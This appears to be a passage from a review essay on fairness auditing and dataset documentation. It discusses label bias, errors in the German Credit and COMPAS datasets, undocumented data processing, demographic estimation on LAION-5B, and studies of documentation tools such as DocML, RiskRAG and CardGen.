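The last row shows the problem, but the auditor can't calculate its figures without information from outside the dataset. One sentence in the documentation would have been enough to warn the auditor: "In a later check, we found that 100 of the 500 women who could repay had the label 'bad risk'." The auditor would then have stopped treating the label as the truth and asked other lenders for repayment records. According to those records, the model identifies 100% of the men who could repay and 80% of the women.

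The auditor might not need repayment records for all 2,000 people. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes a method that uses a small set of records with known outcomes to estimate the missing outcomes in a large set, then combines the two sets. In two audits, one with health records and one with medical images, this cut the variance of the results by about half compared with using the small set alone, which is roughly the gain from doubling the size of the small set. But the small set would have to contain real repayment records, because estimates based on the officers' labels would repeat the officers' mistakes.

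Without the sentence, an auditor might still find signs of trouble in the data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) presents an audit for datasets in which people have outlined objects in images. The audit can detect which group has the less accurate outlines, and whether they tend to be too large or too small, without a correct set to compare them with. It works best when the errors affect only part of a group, and its results indicate possible bias but do not estimate the true error rate. A similar test on the loan data might prompt an auditor to ask for repayment records, but it could not establish that 100 women had the wrong label.

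Ceccon and colleagues could measure the harm from their altered labels because they had an unaltered test set. An auditor who receives a single file from a bank usually has no unaltered data to compare it with.

### German Credit and its missing women

German Credit, a dataset about loans, has an incorrect code table. It covers 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and researchers often use it to test methods for measuring or reducing unfairness. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) examined 558 articles on fairness and found it in 35, which made it the third most popular dataset after Adult, a set of US census records, and COMPAS, which concerns criminal defendants.

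The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) combines sex and marital status in one column. It lists five codes for that column, each of which appears to cover only men or only women. For example, A92 stands for women who are divorced, separated or married, and A93 stands for single men. Anyone who trusts this list can sort the borrowers by sex.

Ulrike Grömping showed in a 2019 report that the code list for the German Credit dataset is wrong. In the corrected dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), single men and non-single women share a code in the column for marital status and sex, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from it.

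Suppose 300 people have the shared code, 200 of them women and 100 single men, and a model approves 60% of women and 80% of men. An auditor who counted all 300 as women would calculate an approval rate for women of (120 + 80) ÷ 300, or about 67%. The gap between men and women would appear to be 13 percentage points instead of 20. The auditor could not correct for this because the real proportions of women and single men are unknown.

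The original page also lacks information about the population. According to the corrected entry, the builders heavily oversampled bad credits to reach 300 out of 1,000, so 30% is not the bank's default rate. Fabris and colleagues add that everyone in the data had been granted a loan, so the data excludes applicants the bank rejected.

The problem began as wrong documentation, and nothing suggests that anyone was hiding the error. But the same repository has hosted both versions since November 2019, and the text of the older page still gives the old codes without a warning. Whoever maintains that page has therefore had access to a correction, though there is no record of anyone deciding to leave it out.

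Fabris and colleagues use German Credit to explain what they call documentation debt, the cost that builds up when a research field works with poorly documented data. Its two causes are opacity, where nobody has written the information down, and sparsity, where the information exists but does not reach the people who need it. Grömping's correction is an example of sparsity, since Fabris and colleagues found articles from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex as a protected attribute in German Credit.

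Researchers still use German Credit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) tests a new auditing method on COMPAS and on German Credit, which it divides into four groups. German Credit also records age, so researchers can reasonably use it to study that, but they need another dataset to compare men with women.

### 998 extra people in the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a score that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, matched them with later arrests, and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. It published the data, which became one of the most widely used datasets in fairness research.

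Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica had selected people for its file on reoffending within two years. ProPublica had arrest records up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had received their score by 1 April 2014. It applied this cutoff only to people with no new arrest, so the file included 998 people who had been arrested again but had received their score after the cutoff.

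Including these people raised the share of defendants arrested again within two years from 36.2% (2,253 of 6,216) to 45.1% (3,251 of 7,214). The table shows how this changed some of the figures that auditors compare. Like ProPublica, Barenstein counts a medium or high score as a prediction that someone will reoffend.

| Measure | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
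|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| Scored medium or high, of those not arrested again | 44.8% | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Arrested again, of those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

The second row is the false positive rate, on which ProPublica had largely based its charge of bias. It does not change, because it counts only people with no new arrest, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The third row changes substantially. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had defended the score with the same kind of figure, which it calculated from ProPublica's data without noticing the mistake.

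ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, and Barenstein accepts that the mistake may have limited practical importance. But an auditor who doesn't know a selection rule can't tell whether it will affect a result. In this case, the rule made no difference to one standard measure of fairness but shifted another by 8 to 10 percentage points.

Nobody had noticed this error, so ProPublica was not withholding a known problem. Barenstein could find it because ProPublica had published its data and code. A plot of the dates on which people received their scores was enough to show that everyone in the data scored after April 2014 had been arrested again. Researchers had been using the data for three years, and a plain sentence about who was in the file might have led somebody to question the rule sooner.

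The labels in a corrected file may still be unsuitable as ground truth, because they record whether police arrested someone again, not whether that person committed another crime. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, the data has label bias. Fabris and colleagues point out that a model can then have equal true positive rates on the COMPAS data and still be unfair in reality, much like the model in the loan example.

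### Processing that researchers do not describe

Even if a dataset's builder has documented it well, its users may change it without describing how. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 publications on fairness. For the 262 uses that involved a prediction task, they checked whether a reader could reconstruct how the researchers had used the data.

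In half of these cases, readers could not tell which columns the model had used, or would have had to guess. In 16% they had too little information to work out what the model was predicting, and in 9% too little to identify the protected attributes. Source code would have answered many of these questions, but it was available for only 39% of the 280 uses.

The COMPAS data has six racial categories. Of the 59 publications that explained how they handled race, 38 dropped some groups and 20 merged them. Only one kept all six categories, and no other kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. Those groups are very small in this data, so results for them would have been uncertain, but a reader who sees only that a model is "fair on COMPAS" will not realise that nobody tested whether it was fair to them.

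To find out how much such choices matter, Simson and colleagues examined Bank Marketing, a dataset on whether customers of a Portuguese bank agreed to open a savings product after a phone call. The official source offers four versions. Across the nine publications compared, researchers used two of these versions, chose different protected attributes (age, job or marital status) and divided customers by age in three different ways. Altogether, they used the dataset in seven different ways.

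The researchers trained 13 models on each of the seven versions and ranked them separately by how well they predicted and by how equally they treated the groups. They then measured the correlation between the rankings from different versions, where 1 means the models come in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

The average correlation between versions was 0.747 for predictive performance, so a developer would have chosen roughly the same models whichever version they used. For fairness it was 0.04, and in one comparison the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another.

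The correlation of 0.04 somewhat overstates the effect of data processing, because some of the versions differed in which attribute they protected. There is little reason to expect the model that is fairest to different age groups to also be fairest to married and unmarried people. Comparing only the versions that divide customers by age in different ways would be a cleaner test. Still, a reader who learns only that a model was the fairest on "the Bank dataset" does not know who it was fair to, which is a serious gap whatever the exact correlation.

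Dataset users made these omissions, so better datasheets from builders would not have prevented them. The omissions also do not show that anyone was hiding an inconvenient result. Simson and colleagues suggest that researchers simplify the groups partly because many methods work more easily with two groups.

### FairGround

Several of the same researchers have since tried to fix the problem. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets for fairness research with a program that downloads and prepares them. People annotated each dataset with 35 kinds of information, including its country of origin, its protected attributes and which outcome is desirable. The program calculates another 27, such as how common each group is and how much of its data is missing.

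FairGround treats each version of a dataset as a separate entry, so "Bank" becomes four entries. Its creators left out some versions of COMPAS because they could not work out how those differed from ProPublica's release. An auditor who uses FairGround can report which entry and settings they chose so that others can repeat the audit on the same data.

FairGround does not correct the datasets it includes. It keeps COMPAS as ProPublica published it, and the old German Credit file alongside the corrected one. One of its ready-made collections uses the old file, with foreign-worker status as the protected attribute. Fabris and colleagues had reported that the original documentation reverses the codes for that column. An auditor who relied on those codes would get the size of any gap right but name the wrong group as disadvantaged.

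FairGround also has a setting that reduces every protected attribute to a majority and a minority, because many methods for reducing bias accept only two groups. Simson and colleagues had criticised this practice a year earlier, but in FairGround anyone can see that the groups have been merged and change the setting.

The creators used the collection to compare seven methods for reducing bias, training 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and rankings varied considerably between datasets. A developer who picked a method because it had worked on one well-known dataset might well find that it did little on their own data. The combined strength of a dataset's proxies, which Ceccon and colleagues include in their data bias profile, helped to predict how well every method would work.

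### Estimating who is in a dataset

Many large datasets do not record protected attributes. LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images used to train image generators, does not list the age, sex or race of the people shown. For *Unmasking LAION-5B* (June 2026), Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar used software to estimate these attributes from people's faces.

The researchers sampled about a million image addresses from the two main parts of the dataset and were able to download 464,161 images. They used a program to find the faces and discarded any that were too small to analyse, which left 79,902 faces. They then used two other programs, FairFace and DeepFace, to estimate each person's age, gender and race.

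Both programs found more men than women, but FairFace estimated the share of men at 57% to 61%, depending on the part of the dataset, while DeepFace estimated it at above 70%. The researchers give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but that covers only the random variation from sampling images, and the two programs differ by at least nine points. Quoting the margin of error without mentioning this disagreement would make the result look far more precise than it is.

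The programs are also more accurate for some groups than for others. On its own test images, FairFace correctly identifies the race of 93.7% of White people but only 75.4% of others. If it were equally accurate on a dataset of 600 White people and 400 others, it would correctly label about 562 of the White people. If it confused the others only with one another, it would label 56% of the whole dataset as White. If it mistook them only for White people, that figure would be 66%. The true figure is 60%, and the auditor could not tell from the program's results whether they were too high or too low.

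For some smaller groups, even the direction of the measured bias depends on which program is used. DeepFace's results suggest that Black women are underrepresented relative to what the overall shares of women and Black people would predict, while FairFace's suggest that they are slightly overrepresented. Auditors using either program alone would have reached a definite conclusion.

The margin of error also does not account for the more than half of sampled images that could not be downloaded. If pictures of some groups disappear from the web faster than others, the remaining sample will be skewed. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that their two programs may share biases, and that checking the results would require people to label the images or describe themselves.

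An auditor can still learn more from the study than from no documentation at all. In both programs' results, men, White people and adults aged 20 to 39 were the largest groups, and software errors are unlikely to account for all of that. But the researchers compared the racial breakdown with an even split, not with the population that a model will serve, and they warn that an imbalance in a dataset does not translate directly into a biased model.

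LAION-5B is a case of missing information. Like the builders of scraped voice datasets, its builders had no demographic figures to withhold.

Auditors sometimes have demographic information for only some of the people in a dataset. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines how this affects audits that compare several ways of reducing a model's bias and recommend one. Hiding some people's group labels sometimes changed the recommendation, but so did keeping every label and repeating the audit with a different random starting point. In one test, repeating the audit changed the recommendation more often than hiding labels did. Auditors should therefore check how much the recommendation varies with complete data before they blame missing data for an unstable result.

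### Testing the model without its records

Auditors who can examine a model's effects on people may not need to know how its training data was built. For example, Northpointe's training data and model were proprietary, but ProPublica used public records to show that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants had received medium or high risk scores almost twice as often as White defendants. The arrest records did not depend on Northpointe's cooperation, and documentation from the company could have been incomplete or misleading.

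Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluation is the main obstacle to fairer generative models. They consider the opposing view that the root problem is biased and poorly documented training data, and reply that nobody can tell whether better data has helped unless auditors measure fairness consistently.

Their own experiment supports this. They asked one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write about people identified as Christian or Muslim men or women, and counted how often the answers contained stereotyped words. They used four types of request and flagged the model if the rate for any group exceeded 5%.

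| Type of request | Highest rate for any group |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List points about an incident at work | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who asked only for memos would have passed the model, and one who asked only for stories would have flagged it for all four groups. The training data was the same throughout, so no datasheet could have resolved the disagreement. The experiment tested only one fairly small model, and a high rate for every group does not necessarily mean that the model treats some groups worse than others. Still, the experiment shows that auditors have to document their own choices too. Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" that would record the requests, the groups, the scoring method and how the auditor counted refusals to answer.

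They would accept a card from a company that keeps its training data secret, as long as the company describes the test and what it has withheld. This is reasonable for comparing two models but less useful for finding out why a model favours one group.

ProPublica could test the model's results without Northpointe's documentation, but it could not determine from them whether the difference in false positive rates came from Northpointe's training data, the questions defendants had to answer, or differences in policing. It also had to build its own dataset for the test. That dataset needed documentation too, because it contained a selection error that went unnoticed for three years and its labels recorded arrests instead of crimes.

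Outcomes are also available only after the model has made decisions about people, and often only for some of them, as with the lender's repayment records.

Suppose an auditor notices the gap in approval rates anyway, and the lender agrees to equalize the rates by approving 100 of the 600 women it refused. Of those 600, 100 could repay, but the officers labeled all of them "bad risk", so the labels can't help the lender choose. If it chooses at random, it will pick on average 17 women who could repay and 83 who could not. The approval rates would then match, but about 83 women who could repay would still have no loan, and another 83 would have a debt they could not pay back. To do better, the lender would have to know that the labels were wrong and replace them.

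## What gets people to document more?

Prompts and required questions can get people to write more about ethics, but there is little evidence that either gets dataset builders to record a bias they already know about. The experiments are small, and most tested readers of documentation rather than writers. None of the studies below compared what builders wrote with the problems they knew about.

### Readers with and without a datasheet

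Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps people notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. The 23 participants all worked with training data, and eight were students. They read a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had selected so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% White people. They then had about 25 minutes to plan how to use the data while thinking aloud.

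Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It disclosed that the website the photographs came from had mostly male and White users, and that the people shown had not necessarily agreed to publication. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem before anyone asked about one, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet.

This result is promising, but the sample was very small. Eleven people raised a problem unprompted. If the datasheet had made no difference, seven or more of them would still have been in the datasheet group by chance about 15% of the time. The difference was also smaller for the bias Boyd had planted. Five people with a datasheet and four without brought up biased training data unprompted, although the study's totals for this issue don't quite agree. Other participants talked about privacy, or about what happens to a customer the system wrongly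 identifies as a thief.

One participant read the datasheet quickly, joking that much of it was irrelevant, until they reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The answer was no, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Builders who have not checked for a problem can therefore still help readers by saying so. But a datasheet can also reassure people. Another participant took its existence as a sign that some concerns had "obviously been aired", though they then read it critically. A third had the datasheet but did not read it, and raised no ethical problem even when asked directly.

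That direct question came at the end of an interview after the task. By the end of the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had raised a problem, but five did so only in answer to the question. Some of those five may have already had the concern but thought it was outside the task, while others may have thought of it only when asked.

The study took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so participants may have been unusually alert to race and policing. Because Boyd wrote the datasheet, the experiment shows only what readers do with an existing disclosure.

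### Prompts while people work

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) tested people who write documentation in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They built DocML, an extension for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code. DocML shows the headings of a model card in a panel beside the code. Users can point at a heading to see what belongs there, and some headings link to good examples. DocML points out any empty sections when a user tries to export the card.

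The researchers randomly divided 16 people who had shared models before into two groups of eight and gave one group DocML. Both groups had read about model cards beforehand. In the first of two 20-minute tasks, participants chose between two models and completed the model card for the one they chose. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. One described the sensitive features the model used and how it might affect two groups of people. The other two noted that the model used race and ethnicity. However, one of the three had access to DocML only at the end of the second task because of a technical fault, so DocML may not have prompted that person's entry. Even counting all three, there is a one in ten chance that they would all have been in the DocML group if DocML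 had no effect.

DocML did not help people correct errors already in the card. The researchers gave every participant a card that contradicted the code in three places, a total of 24 errors per group. People with DocML fixed nine, and people without it fixed ten. A reminder that a section is missing seems to get some people to write it, but it doesn't make them check the other sections.

Bhat and colleagues accept that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. In ordinary work, a reminder might have more effect, because people would otherwise forget, or less, because they would learn to click past it. Participants also worked with data that the researchers had supplied. They could see that it had a column for race, but they had not worked with it before and knew nothing awkward about it to disclose. Someone who built a dataset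 might know, for example, that the labellers rushed the last thousand records, but DocML's general heading on ethics might not bring that to mind.

Still, a reminder that appears during the work looks more promising than a tool people have to seek out. Google released a Model Card Toolkit in 2020, but Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that used it and found only one. They suggest the toolkit mainly helped with reporting test results and did little for the sections on intentions and ethics, which people have to write themselves. General guidance did not work well either. Hugging Face had published training material on model cards, but only one of the 50 popular cards Bhat and colleagues examined from the site discussed ethics or bias.

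### Drafts based on other models' cards

Writing about risks is easier with a draft to start from, and many developers already use somebody else's text. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. Of these, 14% mentioned risks, but most of that text was copied, and there were only 2,672 different risk sections.

A developer who adapts an existing model can reasonably copy its original warning, since the new model may well have the same faults and repeating the warning is better than dropping it. But the copied text does not cover any problems in the data that the developer added.

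RiskRAG drafts a new risk section for a model card. It finds the most similar existing model cards, along with relevant cases from a public database of harm caused by AI. A language model, GPT-4o, then rewrites the risks to suit the new model, links them to possible uses and suggests what to do about them. The developer is supposed to correct the draft.

In the first trial, 50 developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a language model for use in hiring. Each used a RiskRAG report for one model and the risk sections of an ordinary model card for another. On a five-point scale, they gave RiskRAG 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks and the ordinary cards 3.40. They also rated RiskRAG a point higher for explaining how to reduce the risks, and 74% preferred it. The two did not differ significantly in relevance to the task.

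The second trial was harder because participants had to choose between two models for a task such as transcribing speech for subtitles. Rao and colleagues recruited 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Participants explained their choice, read about a past failure and the risk reports, and then chose again. Everyone did this once with RiskRAG and once with ordinary cards. Three of the researchers scored the explanations by counting the risks and remedies mentioned and judging the quality of the argument. Developers and designers gave significantly better explanations with RiskRAG. Media professionals improved too, but not significantly.

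The paper also concludes that RiskRAG made people more cautious, and the evidence for this is weaker. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading the reports, but the drop was not significantly larger with RiskRAG than with ordinary cards. Developers changed their choice of model 82% of the time with RiskRAG and 76% of the time without it, so ordinary cards also made many of them think again. (The account of a past failure, which everyone read, may have had as much to do with it.)

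One developer said an ordinary card seemed to be "actually hiding information about its risks". So users don't always take silence about risks as a good sign. A vague risk section can make at least some readers suspicious, which gives builders a reason to be specific.

Participants in both trials read finished reports and did not have to correct a draft or decide whether to publish it. The trials therefore show that a fuller report helps readers, but not that RiskRAG gets developers to disclose more. RiskRAG is also limited in what it can disclose because it draws on the cards of similar models. Suppose the builders of a speech dataset recruited all their older speakers from one care home. RiskRAG might warn that the model could perform badly on older voices, but the cards it draws on would contain no information about how those speakers were recruited.

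### Can a language model write the card?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, drew instead on documents about the model itself. They collected thousands of model cards, along with the papers and code descriptions those cards refer to, in a dataset called CardBench. Their program, CardGen, works through a template of 31 questions. For each one, a language model picks out the sections of the paper and code description likely to contain the answer, retrieves the most relevant passages and writes an answer from them.

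People then compared cards for 50 models. Each model had one card written by a human and seven written by different language models. The table shows the scores for the human cards and for those by the three best-known language models.

| Quality | Human | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 6.21 | 4.99 |
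| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 |

The eight scores for each quality add up to 36, so they appear to be average ranks from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). They show which cards people thought were better, but not by how much. The human cards were usually among the least complete and the most accurate, with Claude 3 Opus close behind on accuracy. The researchers had chosen human cards that Hugging Face's own staff had rewritten, so these were not typical of what developers write.

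The language models did worse on bias than on technical results. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade how well the retrieved passages supported each answer. On the question about bias, risks and limitations, Claude 3 Opus scored 71 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 64, compared with 85 and 86 for summarising test results. Papers usually report results in detail but often include little about bias, so the models probably had less source material and relied more on general knowledge.

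These models are more than two years old, and current ones should make fewer unsupported statements. But even a perfectly faithful summary of a paper will leave out a known bias if the paper does. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that papers and code descriptions may exaggerate a model's merits, and that a generated card may repeat the exaggeration.

A program could easily report that officers marked fewer women than men as good risks in the bank's loan dataset. It could just as easily make the same kind of comparison in every labelled dataset with a column for sex, whether or not the builder wanted to think about fairness. But it couldn't detect that 100 of the women had the wrong label, because the evidence for that is in other lenders' records and the builder's memory.

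If the builder had mentioned the check in an email, a language model with access to the email could find it and suggest an entry. If the builder never wrote it down, the only way to learn about it is to ask. A program could ask, for example, "Have you ever compared these labels with another source, and what did you find?" That would be closer to DocML than to CardGen, and the language model would interview the builder instead of answering for them.

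Automatic drafts could even make the omission harder to notice. DocML warns people about empty sections, so it would not flag a section as empty once CardGen had filled it. A busy builder might read a page of plausible general risks, find nothing wrong with it, and publish it without adding the 100 labels. Neither Rao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested whether developers add what they know to a draft. Researchers could easily test this by giving half of a group of builders a draft and the other half a blank form, then counting the problems specific to their own data that each half reported.

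### Compulsory answers

A conference or website can also refuse work that lacks the required documentation. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their research, covering harms as well as benefits. Most earlier machine learning papers had no such section, so the rule changed what people wrote. But researchers doing theoretical work could comply by saying they foresaw no consequences for society, and others could write in generalities.

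Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 and concluded that the conference needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what it expected. By then NeurIPS had dropped the requirement. In 2021 it used a new checklist to ask authors, among other things, whether they had described the limitations of their work and discussed its potential negative effects on society. Answering no did not automatically lead to rejection.

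A checklist is quick to complete and easy to check, but a "yes" shows only that the paper discusses the issue somewhere. A checklist can also lead authors to do no more than it asks, as seems to have happened with consent in the dataset papers that Bhardwaj and colleagues scored. However, far more NeurIPS dataset papers than journal papers mention a social concern. The conference's rules may have contributed, but NeurIPS authors may also have been more used to discussing bias, and no comparable group of NeurIPS authors was exempt from the rules.

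The 2020 statements are an imperfect guide to compulsory bias fields such as those NeurIPS introduced in 2026. In the statements, researchers were asked to predict how their work would affect society, which is difficult even for people who want to answer well. Dataset builders may already know who labelled the data or which groups are missing, so they have less excuse for answering such questions vaguely, though they still can.

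### Fifty-one tools

*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres et al., 2026) reviewed 59 publications, 51 of which proposed a tool or framework for documenting datasets. More than half of those proposals date from 2022 to 2024. The review found little evidence that the tools make datasets more transparent or their builders more accountable, although it names Boyd's experiment as one of a few exceptions.

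The review describes four obstacles to adoption. One is that the tools' creators disagree about what documentation is for. Some want it to make builders reflect, some want it to help users inspect the data, and others want to use it to repair disorganised collections after the fact. These aims can conflict. A program that fills in a form automatically saves time but removes the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to prompt.

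Another obstacle is that most of the tools are meant for any kind of dataset and were seldom designed with their intended users. Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving users, and only two included both collecting users' views and building them into the tool. People building a medical image dataset and people building a chat log dataset may therefore get the same questions and have to work out for themselves what counts as a fairness problem in their field.

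The third obstacle is that the tools take more work than their creators admit. The review cites an estimate of six to 24 hours to create a template for FactSheets, IBM's form of documentation. Some of the work is gathering facts. For example, datasheets include a question about how much crowd workers earned, which a data scientist may be unable to answer without access to contracts. Other questions require judgement, such as whether material would offend people from a culture the data scientist doesn't know. Having a language model write the documentation can shift this work rather than remove it, because somebody has to check the output.

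Creators of documentation tools tend to leave others to fit a tool into the systems dataset builders already use. Many hope an enthusiast in each organisation will take it up.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that researchers should pause designing new tools and study what stops organisations from using the existing ones. They want institutions to take over more of the work that now falls on individuals. This fits what practitioners said in the interviews about lack of time and reward. However, they identified the obstacles from how creators describe their tools. They did not measure adoption or interview dataset builders, so their review can't show which obstacle matters most, or that removing one would lead builders to record more bias.

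Companies could give builders practical support. They could keep records of their labellers' pay and instructions so that builders don't have to hunt for them, set aside a day for documentation before each release, and provide someone who knows about discrimination to help with the difficult questions. Hugging Face has already gone further for some popular models by having its own staff write the cards. But staff who weren't involved in building a model have the same problem as CardGen, because they know only what the builders wrote unless they talk to them.

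Institutions can also hinder documentation. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues warn that managers may favour versions of ethics that suit the business, and that employees who resist risk dismissal or a transfer. A central team that collects known problems from builders could pass them on to users, but it could also tone them down first. The review therefore recommends that practitioners organise and agree on standards together, so that no one has to persuade management alone.

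In a 2024 review of documentation frameworks and studies of their use, Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen considered whether documentation helps organisations control the risks of AI. They found that it could help by informing people about risks, making it easier for teams to work together and encouraging them to think about ethics. In practice, weak incentives, poor communication, mistrust and a bad fit with existing work often prevented this. A builder may carefully record a bias, but the team may still release the dataset unchanged because nobody with the power to delay it has read the entry.

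Organisations could test institutional support much as Bhat and colleagues tested DocML. A company with 40 dataset teams could pick 20 at random and send a colleague to spend an hour asking each team what they would warn a friend about before the friend used their data. The colleague would write up the answers for the team to approve. If those 20 teams' datasets had more specific warnings than the other 20, the company would have good evidence that the conversations were worth paying for.
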